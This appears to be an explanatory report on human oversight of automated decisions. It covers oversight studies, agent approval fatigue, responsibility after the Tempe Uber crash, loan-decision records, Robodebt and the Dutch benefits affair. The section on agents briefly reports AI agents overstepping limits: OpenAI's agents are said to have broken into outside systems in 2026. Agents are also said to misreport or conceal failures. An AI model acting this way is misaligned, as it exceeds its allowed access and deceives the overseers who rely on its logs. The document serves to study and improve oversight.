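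Green argues that an oversight rule can lead an agency to adopt software it would otherwise reject. Suppose a council is considering fraud software that is wrong too often to use by itself. The council might reject it if there were no oversight rule, but the rule lets it buy the software anyway by promising that a caseworker will check every result. If she then catches few of the errors, the rule has made claimants worse off, and the council can blame her when something goes wrong. Green proposed that before using an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that their form of oversight works, and obtain public approval.

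Some of the evidence since then supports him. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) lists the belief that humans and machines work better together as a mistaken assumption. The paper is by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions use personal data.

One reply is that the hotline screeners show oversight can work. According to an article in The Parliament Magazine, it sometimes does and often doesn't, so the AI Act should require organisations to test it. They would keep the human reviewer but could no longer treat having one as a sufficient safeguard, which is the practice Green objects to. Article 14 of the Act sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch.

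It is also unclear how often oversight rules lead agencies to adopt bad software. If the law allowed it, an agency short of money might buy the tool and run it without any reviewer, and the woman in hospital would have nobody to call. Green's proposal would prevent that, but a small council may struggle to gather good evidence and hold a public vote for every tool. His criticism is most convincing against an agency that relies on human review as its main safeguard and has never measured how well it works. Measuring this is feasible, and the same measurements would show which changes improve it.

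### Judging before seeing the output

Having people form their own view before they see an AI's suggestion did not protect them much from its errors in the best recent test, a 2026 study by Pesapane and colleagues. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that when radiologists saw a deliberately wrong AI recommendation first, they followed it in 36% of cases. When they gave their own answer first, they changed a correct answer to match the wrong AI in 34%. These figures don't measure quite the same thing, because some of the radiologists who saw the AI first might have been wrong anyway.

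Deciding first also leaves a record, so a hospital can see how often radiologists changed a wrong answer to a right one and how often the reverse happened. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees who changed their rating after seeing the AI's output sometimes did so because it showed them something they had overlooked, and about as often because they trusted the AI more than themselves. Only the first reason shows that they looked at the image again. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

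A heatmap colouring the areas of the scan that influenced the AI helped more. When Pesapane and colleagues added one, radiologists followed wrong recommendations about half as often, in 18% of cases. But explanations don't always help. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in their 2024 review, while studies in the 2026 review that gave explanations showed larger gains over people alone. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds with an explanation. A heatmap may work better because a radiologist can look at the coloured area and see that nothing is there. The explanation in the loan example, "income ended in March", gives the loan officer nothing similar to look at.

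### Planted test cases

Airports sometimes insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage to keep screeners alert and see how many they catch. An office could do the same with claims whose correct result it knows.

Suppose a caseworker reads 100 files a day, and the office adds four more each day with deliberate machine errors. If she catches 80 of the 200 planted over 50 working days, the office can estimate that she catches 40% of such errors, give or take about seven percentage points. Without the planted files, the office couldn't easily estimate this, because it doesn't know which real errors she missed. The planted files also make errors less rare, which should help her stay alert.

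The main difficulty in training a reviewer with planted files is making the files realistic. If they all have a wrong date of birth, she will get very good at checking dates of birth and no better at noticing a hospital stay. The office also has to plant correct results that look suspicious, because otherwise it rewards her for overturning everything. Someone also has to remove the planted files before decisions on them go out.

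### Who reads which cases

Changing which files people read is often cheaper than making them better at reading. The table uses the earlier example of caseworkers who catch 40% of errors and overturn 2% of correct results when checking software that gets 500 out of 10,000 claims wrong. The figures are based on the assumptions that the caseworkers judge independently and that the 1,000 claims the software is least certain about contain 300 of its 500 errors.

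| Arrangement | Errors left | Readings by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews the results | 500 | 0 |
| One caseworker reads everything | 490 | 10,000 |
| Two caseworkers read everything, and either can overturn a result | 556 | 20,000 |
| One reads everything but needs a second caseworker's agreement to overturn a result | 424 | 10,390 |
| One reads only the 1,000 least certain claims | 394 | 1,000 |

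Sending only uncertain cases to people works best here and takes a tenth of the time of a full review, so the caseworker would have time to phone some of the claimants. It doesn't catch the 200 errors in claims the software is confident about. The claimant whose form arrived late because she was in hospital would probably be among them, since a missed deadline looks clear-cut. Random checks and an appeal would still be necessary.

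Experiments give some support to dividing a task between people and AI. In the AutoAnalysis review, people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task than when they didn't. Vaccaro and colleagues stress that this is only an association, and their 2024 review had found just three experiments that divided the work in advance.

When two caseworkers check a result and either can overturn it, together they catch more of the software's errors but also overturn so many correct results that the total number of errors rises. This arrangement makes sense when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. The AI Act generally requires two people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as a face picked out of a crowd, before anyone acts on it. A wrong match could get an innocent person arrested, so it is reasonable to accept more missed matches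 in exchange for fewer wrong ones.

It is also optimistic to assume that two reviewers err independently. Two caseworkers who have both seen a score of 91 will tend to make the same mistake, and each may check less carefully because the other is also checking. Hiding the score and the first caseworker's opinion from the second caseworker would help.

### Keeping track of overrides

Gaudeul and colleagues suggest that organisations review overrides to detect bias and improve the AI. The simplest measure is how often each person overrides the machine, but it can mislead. In the bail study, the good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, so a court could not have used override rates to tell which judges to trust.

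To learn whether decisions were right, an organisation has to look at what happened afterwards. A hospital can often do this, because a cancer that the reader and the tool both missed may show up later. A bank can see outcomes only for the people it lent to. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions, or the AI's, were right. An organisation that can't observe results could have an experienced colleague decide a sample of cases without seeing the score, then compare the answers. The sample should include cases where the reviewer agreed with the tool as well as cases where they overrode it.

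Good records would also let an organisation set different rules for different reviewers. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy suits every decision-maker. The best 10% of judges should keep their discretion, while it might be better to train the others or limit how often they can override the algorithm. That would be awkward in a court, where judges are supposed to have equal authority, but a bank could do it fairly easily.

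### Why approving each step of an agent breaks down

Most of this research concerns a person who checks one result at a time, but an AI agent may take hundreds of steps in a single task. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research group leader whose agent handles dozens of emails and meeting requests an hour. If she spends one minute approving each of 40 actions, she has only 20 minutes of every hour left for other work, so she gains little by having the agent answer her emails.

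People who are repeatedly asked to approve an AI system's actions will probably start clicking "approve" without reading. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue. They also report that experienced programmers take shortcuts when they supervise coding agents. The programmers trust an agent's plan to describe what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes the automated tests. These shortcuts are understandable, since an agent produces text faster than anyone can read it, but the agent's actions can be wrong even when its plan is sensible.

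Errors also build up over a long task. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, each with a 1% chance of doing something harmful. The chance of at least one harmful step is about 87%. If a reviewer catches 40% of the harmful steps, the chance that at least one gets through is still about 70%. To reduce that chance to 10%, the reviewer would have to catch about 95%, which is more than any group of reviewers discussed here achieved. These figures are only illustrative, because the calculation treats the steps as independent and real agents often notice and repair their own mistakes.

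Some harm appears only across several steps. Each week, the research leader might approve a polite message that postpones a meeting with a student. Each message is fine on its own, but after two months the student has had no supervision. Checking every action separately would probably miss this, and a review at the end of the term would find it too late.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers use people's approvals to train later models, careless approvals could also reinforce the behaviour that made careful oversight difficult.

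### Setting limits in advance

Baum and colleagues propose that people do more work before the agent starts. The research leader would write down what the agent may do, what it must never do, which values should guide it, and when it must stop and ask. She might let it schedule meetings and decline advertising, but forbid it to mention unpublished results. It would have to pass her any message from a journalist and ask her before postponing the same person's meeting a second time. She would then read the log every week and change the rules if something had gone wrong.

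The approach overlaps with the access limits described earlier, but a spending cap can work without anyone's attention, while a rule about when to ask is meant to involve a person. She might get three requests a day instead of 300, and could read each one properly. She still has to judge individual cases, but only those where her judgement is likely to matter. For people who supervise agents all day, Mitchell and colleagues suggest adding measures such as deliberate pauses before important steps, rotation between tasks, and regular practice at doing the work without AI.

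There is little direct evidence yet that any of this works better than approving each step. Baum and colleagues make a philosophical case, and Mitchell and colleagues draw mainly on research about other kinds of automation. But the arithmetic against approving everything is strong enough that an organisation whose agent takes many actions should try setting limits in advance, and use planted cases to test whether the agent asks for approval when it should.

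The approach can fail if the research leader forgets to mention a case that matters, such as a student in distress. It can also fail if she writes "be discreet about unpublished work" and the agent still gives the title of an unpublished paper to a rival group. A manager can ask a new assistant whether he understands why discretion matters, and correct him if he doesn't. But Baum and colleagues point out that an agent's answer to the same question doesn't guarantee how it will behave.

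The agent may also break the rules, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026, and the weekly check would then depend on an accurate log. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their reasoning or conceal failures in their reports. The email system should therefore keep the log, so that the research leader can compare the agent's account with what it actually sent.

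## How responsibility is lost among many people, and how it is kept traceable

The research leader can see what her agent did from a complete log, but she still has to work out who should answer for it. That is difficult when engineers, managers, suppliers and operators all contributed to a harm. Responsibility can be lost in three ways. Many people may each have done too little to seem responsible, or nobody may have been able to foresee or control what a learning machine did. The blame may also fall on the person closest to the machine even though much else failed. A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 is a good test of all three ideas because investigators reconstructed it almost second by second.

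### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

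The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, and later switched several times between labels, including bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it did not determine that she was crossing. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, Uber's engineers had not included crossing away from a crosswalk among the goals the software could assign to pedestrians.

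The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. Vasquez got no warning during that second. By the end of it, the braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the crash, and in that situation the software was designed only to give an alert and slow the car gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

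Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and a television show was streaming on her phone throughout. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), however, her lawyers said she was looking at a messaging program on her work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

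Uber had made Vasquez's attention more important by removing other protections. It switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking on, assuming perfect sensors and testing 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the staff in each car from two people to one. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever checked Vasquez's.

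Uber had warnings before the crash. It had already caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules in less than a year. Efrati's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* reports that five days before the crash, the manager who ran Uber's self-driving truck operations tried to raise the alarm. Fortune (2018) quotes his reported email, which said that in February a car was "damaged nearly every other day". The car tests continued after his warning.

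The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

The local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to another county to decide on charges. That county's chief prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" in a short letter, but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). The local prosecutors then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (Meyer, 2019).

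### Many hands

In 1980 the political philosopher Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is responsible for its results. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. Large teams write software, often using parts that other people built, and a fatal fault may lie in how the parts work together.

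The people at Uber who weakened the car's protections had understandable reasons, but each of their decisions was safe only if some other protection worked. Uber's radar used the same frequencies as Volvo's, and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from two systems. A new tablet made it easier for one person to both take notes and watch the road. The one-second delay prevented needless emergency stops.

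Invented figures illustrate the effect. Suppose the software misreads a person in the car's path once in 10,000 trips, and the Volvo brakes, the driver and a second person in the car each miss one such emergency in ten. If these failures are independent, the software errs and all three miss the emergency once in 10 million trips. Disabling the Volvo brakes raises the risk to one in a million, and also removing the second person raises it to one in 100,000. If the remaining driver is bored and misses half of the emergencies, the risk is one in 20,000. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Anyone who made only one of these changes could honestly say that the risk was still tiny.

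Thompson didn't think this excused everyone. He wanted to judge individuals by what they contributed, without automatically blaming the person at the top or spreading the blame evenly. By that standard, the manager who removed the second person from the car should have asked what else would protect pedestrians. The engineer who designed the delay had a better defence if he thought two people were still watching the road.

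Another answer is to hold the whole company responsible. A company can pay compensation and change its methods, and Uber did both. It put a second person back in the car, kept Volvo's braking on, installed a system that detected when drivers looked away, and set up a separate safety department. These changes probably protected pedestrians more than punishing one engineer would have. But if only the company is ever held responsible, the manager who makes the next such decision has less personal reason to be careful.

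### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a deeper problem, because even complete knowledge of who did what might leave nobody responsible. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a harm only if she could foresee it and had control over what caused it.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, so its makers and users can't always foresee or control what it does.
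3. The machine itself can't be responsible.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harms that learning machines cause.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in 2007. If an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime, it could be unfair to blame its programmer, who may have warned that it was unpredictable, or the officer who sent it, who did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, since a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths.

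The third premise is widely accepted. The first is plausible, but it is unclear how precisely a person must foresee the harm. Someone who lets an aggressive dog run loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, and nobody thinks this excuses her. If foreseeing the type of harm is enough, the second premise is much stronger than it first appears. It requires that nobody could have foreseen even the type of harm, or prevented it by testing the machine, limiting it or leaving it switched off.

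The Tempe crash does not meet that standard. No engineer could have predicted the exact series of labels the software gave Herzberg. But Uber knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks, because it used motorised dummies to train its drivers for that. It also knew that experimental software misreads objects, which is why it put a driver in the car. All its Volvos ran the same version of the software, and the company chose when to change it. Matthias was mainly concerned with machines that keep learning while people use them, and his argument is stronger for those.

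A real gap in responsibility can still arise when a careful organisation meets a wholly new kind of failure. Such cases should become rarer as people learn from accidents. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, no developer of similar agents can call a break-in unforeseeable.

### Blaming the nearest person

The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. Blaming this person protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it.

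Tempe partly fits this description. Vasquez was the only person prosecuted, although the NTSB found failures throughout Uber's test programme. The prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. But as the NTSB noted, people are very poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and Uber had left her to do it alone. Her lawyer said that a crash was bound to happen under those conditions.

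Still, she was partly at fault. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Automation bias and boredom can explain why attention drifts, but they hardly excuse streaming a television show. She could also have stopped the car by pressing the brake, so she had far more control than Elish's idea suggests. If there was any unfairness, it was that a court examined her conduct in public, while the prosecutor who cleared Uber did not explain why.

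The NTSB investigates to prevent the next accident, not to assign blame, so its "probable cause" is not a verdict on who deserved punishment. Federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. This may help investigators, since people risk less by telling them what happened. But it also prevents a court deciding on compensation from relying on the most complete account of what Uber did wrong.

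### Replies to the gap

In 2019 Johannes Himmelreich rejected the argument about weapons. He argued that a commander does have control over whether an autonomous weapon causes harm, because she decides whether to use it. In the earlier example, a commander sends a drone to destroy missile launchers. If it hits a lorry carrying water pipes and kills the driver, she did not choose that target, but the driver would be alive if she had not sent the drone. If she knew how often it mistook lorries for launchers, she can fairly be held responsible for taking that risk. His argument is persuasive, but taking a risk is a lesser wrong than deliberately killing a civilian, so it may not satisfy people who want someone to answer for a war crime.

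Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap, because blame is only one of several practices that responsibility involves. When nobody deserves blame, people can still demand an explanation or insist that someone put things right.

Baum and colleagues develop a version of this idea, which they call strict moral answerability. A person whose role is to guard against a kind of harm owes an explanation when that harm happens, even if she did nothing wrong. If the research leader's agent has been turning a student away for two months, the student is entitled to ask her why, however carefully she wrote the agent's rules. The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that nobody can answer for a harm she had no chance to prevent. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an earlier chance, when she decided which precautions to take.

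That seems right for explanations but would be wrong for punishment. It also means several people can each owe a full explanation for the same harm, so the leader can't refuse to answer just because the agent's developer must answer too. The weak point is the reliance on roles, because an organisation that defines everyone's role narrowly can still end up with a harm that was nobody's job to prevent.

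Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci proposed in 2021 that people had been discussing four different gaps under one name:

- a *culpability* gap, when nobody can fairly be blamed or punished;
- a *moral accountability* gap, when the people involved can't explain what they did through the system, even to each other;
- a *public accountability* gap, when citizens can't get an explanation from officials;
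- an *active responsibility* gap, when the people who build or use a system don't see preventing harm as their duty.

Separating the gaps is useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Prosecuting Vasquez at least partly dealt with culpability, but it left the public without an explanation of why the other prosecutor had cleared Uber. Tempe is perhaps the clearest example of the fourth gap. Uber's self-driving division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department and no manager whose only job was safety. Its head of operations was supposed to handle safety as well as run the tests.

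### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for *meaningful human control* over an automated system. The first, *tracking*, requires that the system's behaviour changes when the relevant human reasons change. The second, *tracing*, requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

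Uber's car tracked some reasons well. It sped up when the speed limit rose, and later began slowing for a planned right turn. But it did not respond properly to the most important reason, the person in the road. Baum and colleagues distinguish more broadly between reasons close to an action, such as yielding to this pedestrian, and more distant ones, such as the plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A car could respond perfectly to each traffic sign and still drive in a way its owner would not have chosen.

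The tracing condition is more useful for finding out who should answer. Vasquez knew that the software had limits, but during the crucial second she had no signal that it had detected an emergency and was delaying its response. The engineers understood the delay, but they did not supervise the drivers. Uber may have had someone who understood both the software and the drivers' habits and could have stopped the tests, but the investigation did not identify such a person. An organisation can ask in advance who that person is.

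No engineer can fully predict a large AI model, so it would be unreasonable to require someone who can explain every output. But somebody should at least know the model's error rates, its main faults and the limits of its tests.

### An owner who can stop the system

After a failure, people often disagree about who should take the blame. Gaetano (2026), in *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?*, reports that studies found a wide range of answers, including the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board.

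The bank that refused the joiner a loan for her van could start by naming its head of consumer lending as the owner of the scoring tool. The written scope should name the head of lending, who should agree to the role in writing. She needs the power to switch the tool off without asking permission. She also needs a way to keep lending without it, because that power is of little use if using it stops all lending. The bank could keep enough trained loan officers to handle urgent applications by hand.

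Naming an owner on a form can create another moral crumple zone if she has no real power over the tool. A simple test is whether she could have switched it off yesterday, on her own authority, without damaging her career. Other people should also be able to raise safety problems. After the crash, Uber let any employee in its self-driving division report a safety concern and request a halt to testing.

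Responsibility can also disappear when the tool's owner changes jobs. Before she leaves, her successor should receive and sign for the test results, the list of known faults, the open complaints and any promises the supplier has made. If nobody has signed by her last day, the tool should stop automatically until someone does. Stopping the tool is inconvenient, but it makes an unfilled post hard to ignore.

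A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 makes developers and their teams "fully accountable" for the security, functionality and integrity of code that an AI system wrote or changed. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the code counts as "unverified input" and must pass the same kinds of review and security testing as code written by hand. A human must approve any AI-generated change to a function that is critical for safety or security. Teams must also record which models and versions they used. According to MeriTalk, AI services for the department's proprietary software must let designated authorities audit their use.

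The rule removes the excuse that the machine wrote the faulty line. Recording model versions is also sensible, because if one model turns out to produce a particular security flaw, the department can check other software written with it. But an AI agent can write code faster than a developer can review it. If her manager expects her to approve it all by evening, she will be blamed for flaws she missed while working at a pace she did not choose. Under the instruction, using AI does not absolve the government of responsibility either, so the department should also ask who set that pace.

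### The records behind one refused loan

Suppose the joiner complains three months after the bank refused her. The bank bought its scoring tool from a software company, which uses another firm's language model to read bank statements. The language model recorded her as unemployed because her salary had stopped, and the scoring model then gave her 38 points. To reconstruct the decision, someone would need most of the records in this table.

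| Record | What it would settle | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Her application and bank statements | Whether she had mentioned her new business | The bank |
| The credit agency's report on that day | Whether it listed a wrong debt | The agency; perhaps a copy at the bank |
| The language model's version, instructions and output | Where "unemployed" came from | The software company, and partly the model's developer |
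| The scoring model's version, settings and input data | Why she scored 38 | The software company |
| The cut-off of 50, with its date and approval | Who decided that 38 was too low | The bank |
| The loan officer's actions: files opened, time spent, reasons | Whether anyone really reviewed the case | The bank |
| Test results for newly self-employed people | Whether the fault was already known | The software company; perhaps the bank |
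| The refusal letter | What the bank told her | The bank and the joiner |

These records also help show who should answer for the mistake. If the language model misread the statement, the software company has to explain why it relied on that reading. If the company had warned the bank about self-employed applicants, the bank has to explain why it ignored the warning. If the loan officer had the contract in front of him and didn't open it, he and whoever set his workload have the most to explain.

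The bank has to answer the joiner's complaint, but the table shows that it may lack the two records that matter most. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, describes this as a common problem in Europe. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the instructions, the settings or the later processing that shaped a particular result. The bank's log might contain only a set of bank statements and the number 38.

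The problem gets worse over time because suppliers update or replace the models they host. If the bank runs the joiner's application again in January, the new version might give her 55 points. The bank would then know that something had changed, but not why it refused her in October.

The AI Act will help with part of this from December 2027. Article 12 requires providers to build high-risk systems that can automatically record events, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. Article 26 requires deployers to keep these logs for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, but only the logs they control. Banks must keep theirs with the records financial law already requires. Article 12 lists minimum contents for logs of remote biometric identification but not of credit scoring, so a log could comply with the Act and still not explain the joiner's score.

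The bank should therefore settle this in its contract. Besides notice of updates, it could require the software company to store the version and the intermediate results for each decision, and to hand over these records within, say, ten days of a complaint. A small bank may lack the bargaining power to get all these terms, and the software company may not get them from the model's developer either. In that case, the bank could choose a simpler scoring model that it can run and store itself, even if that model is slightly less accurate.

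Detailed records also have drawbacks. They contain sensitive financial data that someone could steal, and recording every click a loan officer makes is uncomfortably close to surveillance. It would be reasonable to delete most of these records once the time for complaints and legal claims has passed.

After the Tempe crash, investigators could compare Uber's data with Volvo's separate recordings, and the two agreed. Vasquez told them that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no interaction. Police obtained records of the television show from the streaming company. The dashboard video made the road look darker than it was, so relying on it alone would have misled investigators. Uber recorded its checks on drivers only when a check found a violation, so it could not show how often supervisors had looked. A bank that logs only its overrides would have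 the same problem, because it could not prove that anyone had reviewed the applications it refused.

The bank could also rehearse once a year by picking an old refusal at random and checking whether its staff can explain it within two weeks. If a record turns out to be missing, it is much easier to start keeping such records at that point than after a complaint.

### What the joiner may ask

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most stand-alone high-risk uses, including credit scoring. A bank that used such a system to decide on a loan would have to explain clearly the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, even if a loan officer had signed it. Article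 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

The GDPR already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions. The CJEU explained what this means in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough, because she could not tell from it how the agency had used her data. It might be enough to explain to her how different data would have changed the result.

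For the joiner, a good explanation might be that the tool recorded her as unemployed because her salary stopped in March, and that she would have scored 61 with a regular income. She would know at once what was wrong and could send her contract. If the bank told her only that her score was too low, she might spend months paying off a small debt that had nothing to do with the refusal.

Such an explanation can be wrong. If the bank no longer knows which version scored her, it can only guess what that version would have done with other data. A company may also object that a full answer would reveal trade secrets. The court held that the company must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see.

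## When public bodies automate decisions: who answered for the harm

The joiner could try another bank, but someone who depends on a public benefit has only one office to deal with. If that office automates a wrong rule, it can repeat the same mistake thousands of times before anyone stops it. This happened in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan in the 2010s, and inquiries and courts later established much of what went wrong.

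### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme in which Australia's Department of Human Services looked for overpaid benefits. The department compared the income people had reported with their employers' annual returns to the tax office. By law, a benefit depended on what the person earned each fortnight. But the employers' figures often covered a whole year, so the software spread them evenly over the fortnights.

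Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$26,000 in total, then loses her job and earns nothing until the end of June. She correctly reports no income and receives a benefit of A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights without work. The software averages her income over the whole year, as if she had earned A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (a simplified rule), she appears to have been entitled to only A$50 a fortnight. Although she owes nothing, the software calculates an overpayment of 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, and a 10% penalty brings the debt to A$6,435.

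The department had compared these figures for years, but only to choose about 20,000 files a year for a person to examine. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), a compliance officer would read the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, make the employer provide detailed pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the averaged figure, for periods up to five years back, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. If someone didn't respond, perhaps because the letter went to an old address, the software averaged their income. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the online version involved "no meaningful human intervention"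 in calculating debts and notifying people of them.

Australia's Robodebt scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a report that argued for a royal commission. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million. A later statement by the Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after being pursued under the scheme, and it was confident there had been other such deaths.

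Many officials knew about the problem early. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes an analysis from 2014, before the scheme began, in which just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff had calculated by hand. That year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that such debts might not be consistent with it. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and stated that the way the department assessed income would not change.

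Warnings continued after the launch. A compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, raised concerns with her managers in 2016 and emailed the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, in January 2017. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. Officials also withheld the 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman when he first asked for it, and then gave him a false account of how they had handled it. A law firm's advice on the legality of averaging stayed in draft from August 2018. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised on it and two recipients sued.

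### Who paid for Robodebt

The government announced refunds in May 2020. A class action then settled for A$112 million, which covered interest and legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The claimants' lawyers appealed that settlement in 2024, after the Royal Commission uncovered much more about what officials knew. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. Taxpayers bear this cost, though the government had expected the scheme to save A$4.8 billion. Even before the second settlement, the Royal Commission estimated that the scheme had lost A$565 million.

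In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission found that Campbell knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent. It also found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask an obvious question. Morrison rejected the finding. The Public Service Commission reported in 2024 that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had broken the code of conduct, but it could not discipline people who had already left.

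The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate them. Curtis reports in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats* that the NACC said the Royal Commission had already fully explored their conduct and that the NACC itself could not impose sanctions. The NACC reopened the matter after its inspector criticised how its head had handled a conflict of interest.

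On 11 March 2026 the NACC found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials in the other department while they were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The welfare council ACOSS (2026) noted that Morrison and Campbell were among the four the NACC found had not acted corruptly. That doesn't contradict the Royal Commission, since an official can fail badly in her duties without being corrupt in the legal sense.

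The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because key admissions they made to its investigators were inadmissible in criminal proceedings, and the remaining evidence was not enough. Rules that help investigators find out what happened can make it harder to punish anyone for it, as with the NTSB's accident reports.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid parents childcare benefits in advance and checked afterwards whether they were entitled to them. From 2013 it used a risk model, trained on past applications, to score how likely new ones were to contain mistakes, and sent those with the highest scores to staff. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The tax authority needed to know whether applicants were lawfully resident, but not whether they were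 Dutch. The regulator held that using nationality this way was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million, which in effect moved money from one part of the state to another.

Unlike the Australian department, the tax authority had staff examine the flagged applications. But Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these staff were not told why the model had given an application a high score. An official who knew only that the model had flagged an application would tend to look for something wrong with it.

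A rule unrelated to the model made small mistakes ruinous. If parents received €10,000 for a year and could not show that they had paid €500 of their own share, the authority usually reclaimed the whole €10,000. It also refused many of them a payment plan. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. It is unclear how many of them the model had selected, because a separate team also investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped the benefits of all their customers.

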